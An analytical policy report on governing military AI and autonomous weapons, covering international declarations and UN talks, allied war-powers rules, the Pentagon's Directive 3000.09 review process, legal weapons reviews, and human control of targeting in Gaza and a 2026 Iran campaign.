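The Political Declaration had a promising start, with 47 states endorsing it by the time the State Department announced the tally, according to Vergun in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The Biden administration then held one plenary meeting, in 2024, where the endorsing states formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, Harjani (2026) writes that work paused when the administration changed in early 2025, but mentions no formal withdrawal. The practical loss for allies is the working groups, where officials could have compared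 test methods and approval procedures in detail.

REAIM has lost support as its texts have become more specific. Around 60 states endorsed each of the first two documents, in 2023 and 2024. China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 document, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 one, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed the new document on the day, but China and the United States did not. By the summer, the total had reached 45.

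Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members endorsed REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The eight that did not are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). That could explain why Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russian territory and depend heavily on American protection, did not endorse the text. But Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed it, as did Ukraine, which is at war. Dawn also reports that Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defense minister, called the choice facing governments a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each wants responsible limits but fears accepting more than its adversaries do.

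REAIM's *Pathways to Action* would help a coalition if states carried it out. It calls on them to tie each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails, and put accountability into procedures and, "where relevant", rules of engagement. It also encourages states to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments where national security permits. That condition lets a government withhold what an ally would most like to see, such as how often its software mistakes ambulances for launchers. A coalition's chain of command also runs through several countries. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch defense ministry speaker at the summit wanted rules that define responsibility along the whole chain of command.

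According to RSIS, the endorsers also left out of the text three of the five core recommendations made by an expert commission that the Dutch had initiated. One of the three was a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi on April 7 and 8, 2027, and Harjani suggests that it form working groups on specific problems instead of writing a fourth document. That seems more useful for allied forces, because they already share more principles than procedures.

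### The UN talks

On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to advance to treaty negotiations. Nine abstained and five voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States was the only NATO member to vote against, alongside Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But a majority cannot start negotiations within the CCW, which decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

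The parties met in Geneva in November. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold favors a treaty, and parts of the account are secondhand because the talks were closed, but the outcome is not in doubt. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it binds them.

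The two main opponents of a binding protocol gave different reasons. Russia held that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol, and most governments at the conference thought the existing law had been written without automated targeting in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding rules, and warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve "meaningful human control". The Swiss presidency called the result a "significant step forward". The result gives diplomats a text to work on, but either opponent can still refuse to make it binding, and coalition commanders should not expect it to settle anything before 2029.

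Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. That would make the rules stricter for the states that joined, but would probably widen the gap between the United States and many of its allies. Article 21 of the 2008 cluster munitions treaty addresses this problem by letting members fight alongside countries that still use the weapon. A member may not use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is entirely its own. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need a similar article, which would be harder to write because an officer may not know which functions of an ally's drone are autonomous, whereas she would know if she were requesting a cluster bomb.

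On November 20, the final day of the Geneva conference, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This principle restrains very little, because every autonomous weapon involves a human in the sense that somebody switches it on. It may still be a useful starting point for talks between the two governments, both of which declined to endorse the REAIM text.

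### Who decides in other capitals

A coalition commander who wants to use an ally's drones needs to know who in that ally's government can approve it and how long approval will take. Constitutions and statutes cover much of this, though most predate military AI.

In France the president heads the armed forces. Under Article 35 of the constitution, the government must inform parliament of an operation abroad within three days of its start and needs a vote only to continue beyond four months, so a French contingent can arrive quickly. A defense ethics committee of civilian and military members, set up in 2020, advises the minister for the armed forces on what weapons may do. Its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, provided commanders keep control. The minister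 can ignore the committee, but its reasons are public, so a minister who changes the policy can be asked to respond to them.

Germany gives its parliament far more power over each mission. The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 requires the Bundestag's consent before German forces take part in armed operations abroad. In an emergency, the government can act first but must then request consent without delay. The request must state the task, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. Members can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and they can withdraw consent later. If software like Maven lets far fewer people do the same work, a limit on troops restrains a mission less than it used to, so legislators who want to control the use of AI should look at the capabilities listed in the request.

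The law also applies to people who only handle data. In 2003 German crews flew in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war, and the government did not ask the Bundestag for its consent. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that it should have, because there were concrete grounds to expect the crews to become involved in fighting. They could be involved without firing a weapon. It is less clear whether a German analyst who runs targeting software in a headquarters far from the war needs the same consent. A commander would want to know before giving that analyst a job nobody else can do.

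Denmark's constitution requires parliament's consent to use force against a foreign state, except to repel an attack on the country or its forces. The Dutch constitution requires only that the government inform parliament in advance when it sends forces to uphold the international legal order. Dutch governments still seek broad support, though the constitution doesn't require it. These parliamentary votes authorize a mission but don't set details such as an alert threshold. Ministers and officers then decide those details through requirements and rules of engagement.

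China also keeps its army under firm political control, but that control belongs to the Communist Party. The party's constitution asserts its absolute leadership over the People's Liberation Army. The state constitution places the forces under a Central Military Commission whose chairman has overall responsibility, and Xi Jinping chairs both that commission and the party's own. Political officers serve alongside commanders. Formally, the chairman answers to the national legislature, but the party controls its membership, and voters can remove neither the chairman nor the party. A Chinese commander may get clearer instructions about AI than a NATO general does, and may obey them just as faithfully. Civilian control in a democracy also requires that people outside the leadership can find out what the instructions were and replace those who gave them.

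### Working together despite the differences

Allies have long managed disagreements with national caveats, which are limits a government sets on how its forces may be used in a coalition. In Afghanistan, some governments kept their troops out of certain provinces. But in Kosovo in March 2004, caveats kept some NATO contingents from helping to stop riots. *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), by the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, used the same principal-agent reasoning as Feaver and found that multiparty governments tended to restrict their troops more than presidents or single-party cabinets did. If that pattern holds for AI, the tightest caveats will come from countries where a small governing party dislikes autonomous weapons, and they may change after an election.

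A country might attach a caveat on AI that lets its drones attack only while an operator has a link to them. Suppose a commander has twelve armed drones, eight of them under that caveat. All twelve can hunt for launchers until the enemy jams the links, which leaves the commander with four that may be in the wrong valley. That is a serious loss, but the commander can plan for it by putting the unrestricted drones where jamming is likely. An undeclared caveat does more harm, because the commander learns of it only when the drones turn back.

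Common test standards address the problem earlier. Allies would agree on which conditions to test, what counts as an error and how to report the results, and each could then accept the others' evidence while keeping its own threshold. This can greatly reduce the testing each country has to do. If an aid finds 30 launchers out of 30 in independent trials, the results show with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is at least about 90%. If an ally runs 30 more successful trials of the same version under the same conditions, the combined results raise that minimum to about 95%, which either country alone would have needed 60 trials to show.

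Standards take years to agree, however, and software changes within weeks. Governments may also refuse to share results that reveal a weakness if a partner might leak them. The commander has to wait, and may end up with a standard so general that every ally already met it. A narrower standard, for a single task such as finding vehicles from drones, would be easier to finish. Britain's JSP 936 and the American toolkit already ask for some of the same evidence, which gives officials a starting point.

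Shared data labels take less effort. A label on each file could state which sensor and software version produced it, when, whether a person has checked it and what uses the supplying country permits. The terms must mean the same thing to every ally, because one army might use "confirmed" to mean that an analyst looked at the picture and another to mean that a second source agreed. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. Such a vocabulary would help soonest with data labels.

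A rule that requires a second source depends on knowing where each file came from. If one ally detects a truck and another passes on the same detection through its own network, a headquarters may receive two reports and count them as two sources, even though any mistake in the original image appears in both. A label recording the original sensor would show that the reports share one source. Labelling takes bandwidth and operators' time, and a commander must sometimes let a launcher escape because the only file on it is marked "for defensive use only".

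A right to refuse particular tasks covers cases that nobody foresaw. In coalition air campaigns, each contributing country can place an officer in the headquarters, often called a red card holder, who may veto the use of its aircraft against a target. The Netherlands had one when Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015. The explosives inside blew up and killed dozens of civilians. An official Dutch inquiry concluded in January 2025 that the country had relied too heavily on American information about the target. A veto is of little use if the officer sees only the coalition's summary. When AI is used to assess a target, the officer would need the original image, the software's score and a list of what its assessment left out, early enough to read them.

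The commander loses that time. If a launcher will leave in half an hour and a red card arrives after twenty minutes, another country's crew has ten minutes to plan and carry out the strike. The commander can keep a second crew ready, which takes it away from other work, or send the most difficult targets to whichever ally refuses least. The second option is tempting but deserves watching, because the coalition as a whole then fights by its loosest member's rules even though no country has formally changed its own. The government whose drone found the truck may also not learn who bombed it. Allies could limit this by attaching the supplying country's conditions to the target file, so that a target one state will not strike without a human check still gets that check when another state takes it over.

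## Reviewing a system before it is used

A product that meets its requirement still needs permission before a unit may use it. In the United States, a new weapon may have to pass several checks that people lump together as "review". *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes them. Lawyers assess whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, and testers find out what it can and cannot do. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials must also decide whether the design satisfies Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

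Suppose the Army wants twelve small armed drones that hunt together for trucks carrying rocket launchers. An operator marks an area ten kilometers across, sets a limit of forty minutes and launches them. The drones search the area, compare camera images, assign a truck to each attacking drone, and dive. The operator can watch and call them off while the radio link works, but they continue if the enemy jams it.

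### Does the directive cover the drones?

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the directive, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target. The Army's operator chose an area and a time but not a specific truck, so the drones are autonomous, even though the operator can call them off.

The drones would be semi-autonomous if they attacked only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator had selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sees six trucks on a road and sends the drones after those six is therefore using them semi-autonomously, but an officer who tells them to attack any launcher truck in the valley is not. Missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that make it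 likely the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though officials and commentators often talk as if it did. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, lists this belief among the myths about the policy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones or anything that is not a weapon system, so it would not apply to an unarmed scout that found the trucks.

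### Which uses are exempt

Some covered weapons are exempt from senior review and need only the approvals that any weapon needs. The exemptions depend on intended use, so the same drones can need senior review for one job but not another.

| What the drones do | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack six trucks that the operator picked out on a road | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drones have no autonomous mode |
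| Hunt for any launcher truck in a valley | Autonomous | Yes |
| Stop a mass drone attack on a staffed base, under an operator's supervision | Autonomous | No |
| Attack equipment that threatens an uncrewed boat, under an operator's supervision | Autonomous | No |
| Jam the trucks' radios without damaging anything | Autonomous | No |

An Army program office could not avoid review by promising to use the drones only against trucks an operator had picked, because the drones would still have the autonomous mode. A commander who received them for base defense could not send them out to find and attack targets without the senior officials' approval.

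The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop, since a supervised robot that defends other robots needs no senior review if it targets equipment and not people. The directive does not explain how this distinction applies to a truck with a driver in it. It refers readers to a military dictionary for the meaning of "materiel", the exemption's word for equipment.

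### Two approvals and the tests between them

The hunting drones fit none of the exemptions, so they need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all agree. Emil Michael held the research post when he negotiated with Anthropic. Before fielding, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. At each stage, two of the three reviewers are civilians, and any of the three can stop the weapon. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers supports the reviewers and will tell a program office whether it needs to apply for approval.

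At the first review, the officials mostly judge a design and plans. They would ask what the drones do when the forty minutes run out, how the design protects a farmer's truck, how easily an enemy could take control, and whether the test plan is good enough. Government lawyers must have completed a preliminary review by then.

However, formal development starts fairly late, after the preliminary design review for most programs. Laboratory work and field experiments need no senior approval. That gives engineers room to try things, but a firm may have a flying prototype, and a good deal of money invested in it, before any of the three officials has reviewed it. The rule on fielding is stricter. It covers any operational use, so the Army could not use the drones in war without approval by calling them prototypes.

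Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the directive's 2012 version, reads the directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. If one of these drones cannot finish within its limits, it has to break off or contact an operator for instructions. Jamming prevents that contact, so the drone has to enforce the forty-minute limit on its own. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Reviewers would have to decide whether a timer is enough when nobody can reach the drone for half an hour.

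Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that the drones work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers would need decoys, jamming, repainted launchers and plenty of civilian trucks. They must also look for unintended behavior, such as all twelve drones diving on one truck because each had reported it as a new target. They test whether the drones resist hacking and whether engineers can reprogram them quickly when something goes wrong. By the second review, the program office has to replace its earlier plans with results. It also needs trained operators, a completed legal review and a way to notice when the battlefield no longer resembles the test range.

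The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it does not specify how many mistaken attacks on farm trucks would be acceptable. It puts the under secretary for research in charge of overseeing minimum thresholds. Deciding what is acceptable is the same kind of choice as picking the launcher aid's alert setting, but more senior officials make it. Taking that choice to two civilian appointees is better than leaving it to a project office, provided that the papers they receive include the error rates.

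### Waiving the review

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists this among the loopholes that the revision kept from 2012. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire could claim an urgent need for almost any weapon that hunts rocket launchers.

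A waiver removes only the senior approvals and the checklist that goes with them. The duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it are in other parts of the directive, so a properly waived drone could reach a unit without the under secretaries having seen it, but not without tests. Congress has also taken an interest in who is notified of waivers, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers.

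Hegseth's January 2026 strategy may have opened another route to a waiver. No statute requires senior review, so it falls within the reach of his Barrier Removal Board. But the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the review, so a program office that got its waiver from the board would be testing whether the strategy or the directive prevails.

### Has the Pentagon changed the directive?

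The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December 2026. On June 5, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported the resulting early September deadline. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 directive as in force. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have signed a text that it has not released. Until it publishes one, program offices and legislators outside the process can consult only the 2023 version.

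It is also unclear which way a revision would go. NSPM-11 aims to speed up the adoption of AI and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. But according to the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the annual review of the directive is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. A revision could both shorten the approvals and tighten the rules on command.

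Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth on June 12 to object to the pace, partly on military grounds. He argued that if a badly tested weapon hits allied troops or local civilians, the host country may close its bases or airspace to American forces. This gives an enemy a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such an incident (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including from targets that AI recommends to people, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. Gallego was warning about what a rushed rewrite could do before any outsider had seen a draft, so his letter is not evidence that the drafters planned to cut the tests.

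### The dispute over definitions

Part of the argument about the revision concerns what an autonomous weapon is. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July), Tan (2026) argues that people in the debate conflate different terms, and that the Pentagon should tighten its existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a bigger change. It would treat the "AI-enabled kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. The kill chain here is the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

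Whether the launcher hunters need review can depend on a few words in a definition. If the drafters let "specific target group" include a type of vehicle within a marked area, the operator who marks the valley would count as having selected her targets. The drones would then be semi-autonomous, and no under secretary would have to review them, although the drones and the risk to farmers would be the same. Defining "autonomous" weapons as only those that no operator can interrupt would have much the same effect, because the drones can be recalled while the link works.

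Tightening the phrase has drawbacks too. If it required an operator to have seen each target individually, some missiles that crews now fire at a known formation could count as autonomous. The three reviewers would then spend their time on familiar weapons and might give unfamiliar ones less attention.

CSIS has a good point about where the important choices happen. Software that ranks forty trucks as targets may do more to determine who dies than the drone does. But a wider definition would not by itself bring that software under senior review. As long as an officer picks the target from the list, the whole arrangement would count as semi-autonomous under the directive, and semi-autonomous systems are exempt from that review. The Pentagon would also need a new review rule, and it would have to decide which of the many updates to a program like Maven an under secretary should review. Tan's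 more modest approach looks better for the drones, because a program manager can apply the existing boundary between a group of trucks and a type of truck.

### The weapons legal review and what it misses

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether they can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States is not a party, but Wood and Hamilton write that it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, American lawyers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is indiscriminate by nature, or belongs to a prohibited category. If none of these applies, they look at how the force plans to use the weapon and may recommend limits, training or rules of engagement.

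The launcher-hunting drones carry ordinary explosives and no treaty bans them, so the legal question would be whether they are indiscriminate. A lawyer needs the testers' results to answer it. If the drones distinguish launchers from farm trucks well in open country but badly in towns, she might approve them for use only in open country.

This review cannot establish whether the force will use the weapon lawfully. A soldier can still commit murder with a rifle that has passed. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025), an engineer and a lawyer, apply the same reasoning to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli decision-support systems that produced large numbers of targets in Gaza. They argue that both could in principle satisfy Article 36, because the trouble lay mainly in how the military used them. Their argument concerns what the legal test requires and does not show that Israel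 put either system through such a review.

Decision-support software may not get a legal review. A government that reads Article 36 narrowly can exclude a map that ranks trucks because it does not look like a weapon, though a government that gives weight to the words "means or methods" can include it. The launcher aid, with an officer approving each strike, could therefore contribute to hundreds of attacks without either a legal review or the directive's senior review, while twelve drones with the same recognition software would need both.

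Maven shows how a system can move gradually between these categories. Operators' experiments shifted it from video analysis to targeting, a change Assaad and Dorsey call "intention creep". A legal review of the video tool would not have covered targeting, and when a system's use changes through experiment, there is no obvious point at which to request another review.

### Repairs

One remedy is to review how a force will use a system as well as the system itself. Assaad and Dorsey want lawyers involved from the planning stage, and human control and audit records at each step from choosing a target to assessing the strike. An approval could then set conditions on use. For the launcher aid, the approval might be valid only while each officer has six minutes per file, and a headquarters that wanted to cut this to two minutes would have to apply again. Lawyers in peacetime will not foresee every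 shortcut that tired staff take, but inspectors could at least check the logs against a written condition.

Another option is to repeat the review when the software or its use changes. The directive already requires this for autonomous weapons if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. It is hard to judge which differences are substantial. As Wood and Hamilton point out, a small change to the training data can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace, so the size of an update is a poor guide. A change in the error rates on a standard test would be a better reason to call the lawyers back.

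Some machine-learning models adapt after deployment, and Assaad and Dorsey worry that this would leave a one-time review out of date. Others, including Claude according to Anthropic's sworn statements, stay the same until somebody installs a new version, which is a natural time to retest them. A change in how people use an unchanged model is harder to spot. The launcher aid's records could also help reveal such a change, for example if officers started using it in towns.

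Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, where companies could consult them as they wished. Review would then continue throughout development instead of coming only at the end. Like the central legal team that Sari and Evans want for British industry, this would catch problems while they are cheap to fix. But the firm that most needs advice could decline it. An adviser who has spent two years helping to design a drone is also poorly placed to judge it, so a different lawyer should make the final decision. Wood and Hamilton intend the advisers to help firms rather than oversee them, and the proposal cannot replace the senior review.

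Assaad and Dorsey also want governments to use their power as buyers and make suppliers demonstrate compliance before purchase.

### Speed against scrutiny

Militaries have strong reasons to want quick updates. Ukrainian drones cause about 70% of confirmed Russian casualties, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance*, and both sides keep changing their equipment. The Pentagon's "drone dominance" order of July 2025 was meant to speed up purchases of uncrewed systems, which also gives lawyers more weapons to review. Keeping an old version in use is also risky, because a recognition model that has not been trained on the enemy's new camouflage may miss launchers.

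If engineers produce a new version every four weeks and testers need six weeks to check one, a unit will receive software that is between six and ten weeks old, even if the testers always start with the newest version. Skipping the tests removes this delay, but then drone crews, or a civilian driving a farm truck, will be the first to discover a fault.

Removing the three senior officials in Washington from this process would save less time than it seems. The lawyers and the commander need the same test evidence the officials do, and gathering it takes just as long whether or not the officials read it. Wood and Hamilton make this point against those who hope to solve the problem by cutting bureaucracy. Automated tests would help more, and the directive already calls for them wherever feasible.

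The debate would be easier to settle if the Pentagon published how often senior review happens and how long it takes. DefenseScoop (2023) recalled that in March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. In November 2023, the Pentagon was preparing to field thousands of cheap drones under its Replicator program. The Associated Press article *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment. In June 2026, DefenseScoop still found the department "largely unforthcoming." There seems to be no public figure for how long a review takes.

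No weapon had been submitted for senior review by 2019. Perhaps nobody had a suitable weapon ready, or the exemptions covered everything the services wanted. Developers may also have kept a person in charge of target selection to avoid the paperwork, in which case the review requirement influenced weapon design even though no review took place. Whatever the reason, slow processing of applications cannot have delayed any weapon before 2019. Anyone who blames senior review for delays since then should be able to name a weapon it delayed.

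Other approvals are slow. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Supervised defenses of that sort are mostly exempt from senior review, so most of their delay probably has other causes.

### What Autonomous Warfare Command would change

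Hegseth's largest response to the problem of speed is Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, a new headquarters he announced on September 30, 2026. A four-star officer will lead it. The command is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with the technology, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

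Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of November 30 that sets the command's timetable. The planning team will consult Congress by December 31 about the powers the command needs and send the president a choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The command should reach its first working capability by October 1, 2027. Its mission is to work with industry to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly and keep adapting them.

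The reported plan does not change senior review. But it would give AutoWarCom "service-like authorities", which would presumably let the command buy weapons much as the Army or Navy does. Directive 3000.09 requires the heads of the services and defense agencies, and the commander of Special Operations Command, to test autonomous weapons, obtain legal reviews and apply for senior approval. It lists no other combatant command as a buyer. If AutoWarCom is going to buy launcher-hunting drones itself, the revised directive should give its commander the same duties. Otherwise the command and the services could each assume that the other had done the tests.

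A headquarters that buys drones and is responsible for how quickly they arrive will be tempted to treat testing as an obstacle, which is a reason to keep the testers and the three reviewers outside it. Special Operations Command already buys equipment under the directive, so this arrangement is possible, though AutoWarCom would probably submit a far larger number of autonomous weapons for review.

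Congress is involved because creating a new unified command requires a change in the law, Vincent reports. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. The command might then start buying before legislators had agreed on its duties. Drafts of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 also contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the launcher hunters entered formal development in January 2027 and the command wanted them on its first day, the program office would have nine months to finish the tests and pass the second review. It could instead ask the deputy secretary for a waiver.

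## Keeping human judgment real during operations

Senior reviewers approve a weapon for stated conditions, and a commander then has to keep to those conditions during a war. By then, most of the working limits are in orders, which staff officers write in hours and can change overnight. In *From Strategy to Orders*, Vestner (2023) traces military AI from national strategy through doctrine, plans, rules of engagement and orders, and concludes that the underlying issue is how operators and AI interact. Vestner also warns that the advantage of speed may lead armed forces to let AI run more and more of an operation.

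### From a political limit to an order

Suppose a country goes to war to destroy a neighbor's missile force. The defense minister lets software nominate buildings as targets, on condition that a person decides on every strike and that forces spare schools and hospitals. These conditions are too general for a pilot to act on, so the commander's staff has to work out what they mean for each target file.

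The rules of engagement might allow attacks on missile depots, launch sites and command posts in two provinces, and lapse after ten days unless the minister renews them. A colonel could approve an attack on a depot in open country, but an attack on a building within 300 meters of a home, school or clinic would need a general's approval. Before either officer signs, an analyst would have to look at an image no more than a week old, compare the location with the list of protected sites, and note what people now use the building for. The staff would keep the image, the software's score, and a record of who completed each step and when.

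| Control | What it restricts | How it can fail under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes | What forces may attack | Staff stretch a class until "command post" includes an officer's home |
| Area | Where they may attack | Commanders move the boundary as the enemy moves into towns |
| Time limits | How long a permission or nomination lasts | Staff renew files in bulk without looking at them again |
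| Approval level | Who may accept the risk | Commanders delegate downward to clear a backlog |
| Minimum checks | What somebody must know before approving | Analysts tick the box, or check against old information |
| Records | Whether anybody can reconstruct the decision | Staff fill them in afterward, or log a click but not what was on the screen |

Delegation is the easiest of these failures to justify. A general with 200 files to review in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each. The general can approve fewer targets, look less carefully, or give some of the files to colonels. Delegating may well be sensible, since a colonel with twenty minutes per file could do better than a general with two. But if the minister accepted the risk because a general would look at each building near a school, the minister should hear about the change before it takes effect.

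Renewing a target file should take more than a click. Otherwise its expiry date won't make anyone look at the target again, and a depot in Monday's image may be a shelter by Friday.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory, gives a useful way to judge what the person who approves can really do. It draws on NATO research that divides human control into six dimensions. A user needs freedom to choose among courses of action, a way to change what the system does, and enough time. The user must also understand the situation, understand the system, and be able to predict its behaviour. These are matters of degree, so a colonel who has ten minutes and a fresh image but no idea why the software picked the building has a good deal of control on some dimensions and very little on others.

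Live supervision is sometimes impossible. Boardman and McNeish give four causes: jamming, threats that arrive too fast, more systems than people can watch, and more information than they can absorb. Humans then have to exercise control beforehand, through limits on time, area and behavior, preset responses to particular situations, and conditions for calling off the attack. A boundary programmed into a drone still works after the operator loses the link. But it only covers what the staff foresaw, so it wouldn't protect a wedding party on a road inside the boundary.

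### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public account of approval under pressure comes from Gaza, and much of it depends on anonymous sources. In November 2023 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 he described Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

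Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army began to rely on the list after checking several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. One officer described acting as a "rubber stamp" and spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man.

If that is accurate, officers were checking for the wrong error. A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, presumably most of them men. Confirming a target's sex would catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not a male police officer or aid worker whose calls resembled a fighter's. An officer can find that mistake only by reading why the software linked the man to Hamas, which takes longer than 20 seconds.

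The Israeli army denied the central claim. In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently against international law and the army's own rules. The army has been more open about Gospel, writing on its website in 2023 that the system makes recommendations to an analyst and that the goal is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. Such a match could result from good software or from an analyst who always agrees with it.

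Nobody disputes that both systems exist and that the army used them while preparing targets, but accounts differ on how much officers relied on them and how carefully they checked the output. The officers' accounts agree with one another in some detail, but six people cannot speak for every unit, and the army has not published logs that could be used to check either version. Human Rights Watch (2026) refers to Israel's "automated digital tools" in Gaza and notes that only some of them use AI.

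Much of the harm also depended on how many civilian deaths officers were allowed to risk. In December 2024, a New York Times investigation reported that an order of October 7, 2023, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day and said it still followed the law. Making Lavender more accurate would not have lowered the limit, because only someone with authority over the rules of engagement could do that.

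### Tempo in the war against Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude did in Maven differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly a thousand targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true, because a point of interest becomes a target once somebody nominates it.

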